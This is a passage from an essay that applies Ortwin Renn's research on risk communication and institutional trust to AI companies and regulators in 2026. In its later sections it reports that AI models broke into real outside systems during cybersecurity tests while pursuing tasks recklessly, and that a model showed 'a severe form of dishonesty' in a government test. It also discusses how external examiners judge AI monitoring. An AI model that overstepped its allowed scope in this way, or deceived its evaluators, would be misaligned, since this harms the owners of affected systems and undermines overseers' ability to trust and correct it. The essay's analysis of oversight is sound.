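Renn recommends participation in all these versions. But in the surveys that he and Levine reviewed in the 1989 paper, the public's actual opportunities to take part in an institution's decisions hardly correlated with how open people thought the institution was. Renn and Levine called this surprising, but still recommended participation as a way for an institution to show that it keeps to its mandate and has no hidden agenda.

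They did not resolve the conflict, but their later work suggests an answer. The surveys concerned the amount of participation, while Renn came to emphasise its quality. If a town holds twenty hearings about an incinerator it has already ordered, residents will reasonably regard the town as closed to their views. Renn and Kastenholz advised organisations not to convene stakeholders if they only want to convey a message. The same survey research linked perceived openness to transparent decisions, public scrutiny and satisfaction with the procedure, and holding many hearings does not guarantee any of these.

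Participation may also work only on those who take part. Renn (1991), in *Strategies of risk communication*, drew on two experiments with planning cells, groups of citizens who study a policy question and advise on it. He concluded that participants who understand how regulators work come to appreciate their problems. If the procedure is open and fair, trust may survive even when participants disagree with the decision-maker's final trade-offs. He described this experience as limited. It also provides little evidence about the great majority who never sit in a planning cell and may not know that it exists.

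In his 2022 article, Renn expects broader support the more people help with planning, and calls the council in Baden-Württemberg an important instrument for the government's credibility, but he gives no figures on whether other residents trusted the government more because of it. European Union food law nonetheless now calls for a general communication plan that ensures "an open and participatory dialogue with all interested parties", as Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*. They also found that the research literature defines trust and confidence inconsistently, which makes it harder to tell whether such dialogue increases either.

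Participation may be worthwhile even if it does not increase trust. Renn and Levine described the ultimate goal of communication in a democracy as giving every group a fair chance to express its view. That is a good reason to invite residents to discuss a project such as an incinerator, but an organisation that spends money on forums to improve its reputation should know that the evidence that they do so is weak.

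### Trust that an institution has not earned

Renn's advice on peripheral cues is harder to defend. He and Levine advised communicators to use shared symbols, appealing formats and surprising candour to reach people who will not weigh the arguments. If such cues are as poor a guide to the truth as he warned in 2022, an institution could follow much of his advice on presentation and gain trust it does not deserve.

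Renn and Levine thought that risk matters too much to most people for cues alone to persuade them, and that even the best presentation is worthless if the message is weak or false. In his guidelines, Renn also encouraged speakers to describe their own feelings about a risk, but only honestly, because most people can tell when somebody is acting.

His later warning undermines both assurances, because he would have had little reason to give it if people could reliably spot a trained performance. False messages may eventually fail once the record becomes known, but with a slow-acting chemical that can take decades.

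Renn's 2022 recommendations also rely on cues. He advised health authorities to recruit ambassadors whom the target group finds credible, including representatives of alternative medicine. Such ambassadors may well persuade people whom no ministry could reach. But the audience would believe them because of who they are, not because of the evidence, and could as easily believe them about a remedy that does not work.

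One defence of using cues is that dishonest sources will use them anyway, so honest sources would only handicap themselves by refusing. But this doesn't help listeners tell honest sources from dishonest ones. Evaluation may not help either, because Renn and Kastenholz counted increased trust in authorities among the effects to look for, and by that measure a campaign that taught people to trust a negligent regulator would be a success.

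Renn and Levine told organisations to begin by asking whether their performance is good enough to justify public trust, but this leaves each organisation to judge itself. Their structural advice, which includes releasing uncensored emission data and putting critics on the oversight board, is better in this respect. These measures also work as cues, since residents may be reassured without ever reading the data, but the operator of a badly run incinerator would find them much harder to fake than a sympathetic spokesman.

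### Who decides how worried people should be

Judging whether trust is deserved requires a standard for how much trust is right. Critics have raised the same problem about another part of Renn's work, the social amplification framework. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why some risks that experts consider relatively minor arouse strong public concern and have large effects on society and the economy. The framework describes how psychological, social and cultural processes strengthen or weaken the public response to a hazard.

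Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the norms behind this approach. They reject the common view that public trust is in deficit, and see trust as inherent in social interaction. Their objection matters for programme design because, if the experts' estimate is the baseline, a stronger public reaction looks like a distortion and distrust looks like a fault that communication should repair.

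Kasperson's later article with other colleagues, also called *The social amplification of risk framework*, stresses that the process can weaken concern as well as strengthen it, and can change the risk itself. Researchers can therefore use the framework to study why people worry too little, but they need a baseline to judge what is too little, just as they do to judge what is too much.

Renn would have science determine the facts, and the public and its legitimate representatives decide what to do about them. He and Kastenholz wrote that communication can correct some biases in how people perceive risk, but that it should be "up to them and the legitimate policy bodies" to decide how to use the information. Ideally, in their view, listeners weigh the evidence, the arguments of all sides and their own interests rather than readily believing everything. In 2022 Renn again insisted that even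 if everyone agrees on the science, how to weigh the consequences is still a political choice.

This is a reasonable answer, and it means that a programme can succeed even if residents study the evidence and still reject the incinerator. Renn did not always keep to it. The OECD paper advised communicators to stress that thorough assessments protect public health better than suspicions do, while European officials were arguing over how far precaution should guide the control of chemicals. That dispute was partly about values, because officials had to decide how much suspicion was enough to act on. Renn and Kastenholz also acknowledged that people's knowledge, values and world views depend on one another, which makes the work harder to divide.

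The factual half of the division is also difficult, because somebody has to decide which claims count as evidence. Renn assigns this decision to scientific organisations, regulators and the media, and adds that statements meant to guide action must not contradict recognised findings. This works well against denials that the virus existed, but it would have ruled out the claims of Cumbrian sheep farmers, who correctly suspected that some of the caesium on their hills predated the Chernobyl accident.

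## What this work implies for AI companies and regulators

Renn has written about AI mainly as a tool for managing other risks. He and his colleague Pia-Johanna Schweizer examined whether AI could help people notice emerging risks, by which they meant new or future threats whose losses and probabilities are largely unknown. Their chapter is in *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?* by Ammon, Dössel and colleagues (2021), a collection from a working group at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences.

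Schweizer and Renn thought that AI could search large amounts of data for the weak, scattered signals that precede such risks. But a system has hardly any data to learn from when nobody has seen the danger before. Many of the patterns it finds will be due to chance, so people have to decide what counts as a signal. Schweizer and Renn also thought that only people could form new hypotheses to explain a surprising observation, which is much less clear now than in 2021. They wanted people to keep making the moral judgments about what to do, and the public to help weigh opportunities against risks.

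They did not discuss AI itself as an emerging risk, although a catastrophe caused by AI would fit their definition. In *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?*, a lecture on systemic risks, Renn (2025) listed climate change, corruption and political polarisation among the main ones, but not AI.

Ammon and colleagues report that the Berlin working group, to which Renn belonged, reached a dead end in its early discussions of whether AI itself can be trustworthy. The members agreed that only a rational subject can bear responsibility, and that trust in a technology depends on identifiable people accepting responsibility for it. If they were right, people have to decide whether to trust the companies and authorities behind an AI system, which is the kind of decision Renn's older work examines.

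### What Germans think of AI

Renn and the communication researcher Mike Schäfer lead the *TechnikRadar* of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. This survey of German attitudes to technology began in 2017. For *TechnikRadar 2025* (2025), which focused on digital technology and AI, the polling firm forsa ran an online survey of 2,003 randomly selected German speakers aged 16 and over, and weighted the answers.

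According to acatech's *Germans support new technologies and discover the benefits of AI* (2025), opinions of AI depended on how it was used. For medical diagnosis, 66% of respondents found AI useful and 34% found it risky, while 38% found autonomous AI agents useful and 34% found them risky. Of the 1,063 respondents who had used generative AI, 65% were fascinated by what it could do, but 45% had found its output only partly correct.

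The 2025 round also asked who should decide about controversial technologies. Of the respondents, 45% wanted citizens to have more say and 18% did not, while 48% wanted to rely primarily on scientists and other experts. Only 9% thought the government told them enough about the consequences of technology. Renn concluded that scientific organisations should invest more in communication and promote fair, fact-based participation.

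For acatech's *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), forsa questioned 2,009 people in the same way. They accepted AI as a tool much more readily than as a decision-maker:

| Attitude to AI | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I use AI tools without hesitation | 39% |
| I turn to AI when seeking advice | 38% |
| I have no problem with AI making decisions for me | 15% |
| AI makes better decisions than I do | 6% |
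| Delegating decisions to AI restricts my freedom | 44% |
| I fear losing control of my own decisions to AI | 48% |

The share who wanted citizens to have more say rose to 55%, and the share who would rely mainly on experts fell to 38%. Both changes are too large to be sampling error, though the 2026 survey focused on security, which may have affected the answers. Only 9% wanted technology companies to be the main decision-makers.

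The demand for participation was strongest among supporters of the far-right AfD, at 70%. Only 5% of them trusted the federal government as a source on security. This fits Renn and Levine's view that people who lose trust in an institution ask to take part in its decisions, but it cannot confirm that view because AfD supporters differ from other voters in many other ways.

Technology companies do badly on trust as well. In 2026, 10% of respondents considered them a credible source on security, compared with 37% for the federal government, 58% for science and 74% for the police and other emergency services. Only 6% said so of AI applications such as ChatGPT. That question covered security in general. The 2025 survey asked about information on AI, and on a scale from 0 to 10, consumer organisations scored 6.5 for credibility, traditional media 4.7 and the operators of digital platforms 3.2.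 acatech also found that many people wanted the state to control the big technology companies even though they gave politicians little credibility on AI.

Renn's criteria can help a company or a regulator decide what to do about distrust, which these surveys cannot. Four events of 2026 show how the criteria might work in practice. The judgments about these events are inferred from Renn's work and are not his own.

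### Outside examiners and the power to redact

Anthropic publishes assessments of how likely its Claude models are to contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

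METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response.

In October 2026 METR published a further review, this time of the misalignment section of Anthropic's next risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

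The same month, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

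Renn and Levine would probably count much of this in the companies' favour. They recommended that institutions accept external control, and an examiner who publishes an unwelcome verdict is better evidence of such control than one who always agrees. But they also list withholding information among the things that destroy credibility. Some redactions for confidentiality are reasonable, since companies have trade secrets and a description of weak monitoring could help someone evade it, but that description may be what the public most needs to know.

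A partial remedy is for the examiner to state whether the redactions matter. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In October, METR's readers could not see the withheld examples, but they learned whether those examples supported its conclusions. If a company could redact that information too, its examiners would give the public little reason for trust. Delays seem less harmful if they are short.

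### Admitting failure

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

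Anthropic could have described what happened as a simple accident, but it chose the explanation that reflected worse on its product. This is close to the sincerity that Renn asks for.

The performance thesis is less favourable to Anthropic. People expect a company that tests dangerous capabilities to know whether the test is connected to the internet, and candour afterwards does not change that expectation. Four incidents also look more like a pattern than one would. Anthropic may suffer more from this than a less safety-minded competitor would, because people expect more of Anthropic.

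Anthropic was also assessing itself. In September it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but these did not include an incident in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In October Anthropic called its model's conduct in that test "a severe form of dishonesty". Anyone who took the September finding as general reassurance would have had to reconsider within weeks. That does not make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to state the limits of such findings prominently.

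Anthropic shared this problem with Meta and Google. Both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September. If distrust spreads to the whole industry, as Renn and Levine's scheme predicts, a company may gain little from being candid unless the others improve too.

### A regulator that does not explain itself

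In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework.

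The administration does very badly on Renn's criteria of openness and fairness, because outsiders cannot see the rules by which it decides. In its favour, it showed that it would act quickly against a powerful company and would also reverse the action, and Renn and Levine valued flexibility in a crisis. But people who do not know what the officials were testing for cannot tell whether the withdrawal averted a danger or was a mistake.

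Hiding the test questions and some results is easy to defend, because developers who know the exact tests can train their models to pass them, and some results might help attackers. These reasons are much weaker grounds for hiding who runs the tests, what standard a model has to meet, or how a company can contest the result. The secrecy still needs justifying even though the administration says the framework is voluntary, because a company that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models may not feel free to refuse.

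Renn's advice after Chernobyl to keep emergency management separate from promotion is also relevant to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. The department may well be able to evaluate AI models impartially, but if it keeps its reasons secret, people can judge it only by its apparent interests.

### Who decides how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub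 Pachocki.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. Presumably this could make a model more capable without improving its score.

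All three of Renn and Levine's levels of debate apply here. How to measure ability is a technical question, and whether competing companies can be trusted to judge each other's safeguards is an institutional one. Whether anybody should build AI that is far more capable than people is a question of values. That question comes first, because agreeing on how to pass each limit assumes that passing it could be acceptable.

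Kaplan's answer suited the technical question, and publishing the figures counts as openness. It would be unfair to call the discussion of perplexity an evasion, because a limit can't be enforced unless it can be measured. OpenAI's proposal also deserves some credit for stating a value openly. The danger is that the companies will settle on a better measure and consider the debate finished, like the incinerator company that wins the argument about dioxin.

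The German surveys suggest that many people would not regard it as finished. In Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a survey by the digital industry's association, 92% wanted an emergency off-switch for all AI systems. Nearly half feared that AI could wipe out humanity, although a majority still saw it as more of an opportunity than a risk. A perplexity score does not directly address these concerns about control and survival. An agreement among companies would also leave the decision to companies, and only 9% of the *TechnikRadar* respondents wanted companies to make it. Schweizer and Renn's advice on emerging risks points towards including the public before the limits are set, but it does not cover how a citizens' panel in one country could bind companies that compete worldwide.

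### A record for something that has not happened

Renn and Levine's account fits AI least well for catastrophic risks. Institutions earn credibility through their record, and no AI company has a record long enough to show whether it has avoided a catastrophe through skill or luck.

Suppose one company runs a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year and another runs a 5% risk. The first has about a 99.5% chance of getting through five years without one, and the second has about a 77% chance. Someone who started out thinking a company was equally likely to be either one should, after five years without a catastrophe, think it only 56% likely to be the safer one. It might be too late by the time the record was informative. Renn made a similar point in his 2025 lecture, warning against relying on trial and error for risks with tipping points.

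Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes the risk stays the same. If METR is right that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, the quiet years so far are little evidence of how well the safeguards will work on stronger models.

Telling people that the risk is very low may not reassure them either. In the same lecture, Renn said that people feel threatened by technical installations that could cause a disaster because it could happen at any time, and that lowering its probability does not change this perception. He thought trust was decisive for dangers that people cannot see and that develop slowly, and that people without it demand zero risk. AI has features of both kinds of danger. If he is right, a company that revises its risk estimate from 1% to 0.1% may persuade regulators but few other people.

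Companies can build a record on smaller things. People can check whether a company reports incidents promptly, whether its predictions about a new model turn out right, and whether it changes its reports after criticism. This record is indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, and the Cumbrian farmers reasoned in a similar way. Failures are probably more informative than successes. A company that mishandles a test network may mishandle something worse, but running test networks perfectly doesn't show that it could control a much more capable model.

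It is harder to judge a company's warning that its own technology could be catastrophic. The company appears to speak against its interest, and Renn and Levine thought that surprising candour and an openly admitted interest could both win trust. But the company is also telling investors and customers that its product is extremely powerful, and the warning may encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Such a warning can be both sincere and good for business. Renn's criteria do not separate sincerity from business advantage, because they concern how a message looks to its audience.

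It seems better to judge a warning by what the company gives up. A company gives up little by saying that AI is dangerous in general, and more by delaying a product or publishing a specific failure. Anthropic's account of its incidents is the more convincing kind of warning, although even reporting a break-in advertises the model's skill to some extent. If a company warns of disaster and never gives up anything because of it, people have good reason to treat the warning as marketing.

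External control can partly make up for the public's limited ability to check on companies. Resident examiners have the time and expertise that most people lack, and they can see incidents, internal disagreements and discarded safeguards that never appear in a public record. They can also check whether a company's warnings match what it does in private.

The public then has to trust the examiners. That may be easier, since consumer organisations scored much better than platform operators on AI, but probably few people have heard of METR, and the companies decide which examiners to admit and on what terms. A company could choose a lenient examiner next time. METR's published disagreements are therefore valuable because they give it a track record of its own.

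Examiners also cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. In its October review, METR was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. An independent expert with complete access and no redactions would face the same difficulty. External control cannot make up for weak evidence, though it is still valuable because it can show that a company is honest about the evidence it has.

A regulator with legal powers could at least guarantee examiners access without the companies' permission. People would still need to know what the regulator tests and what it does when a model fails, and the US administration was refusing to release information on such a framework.
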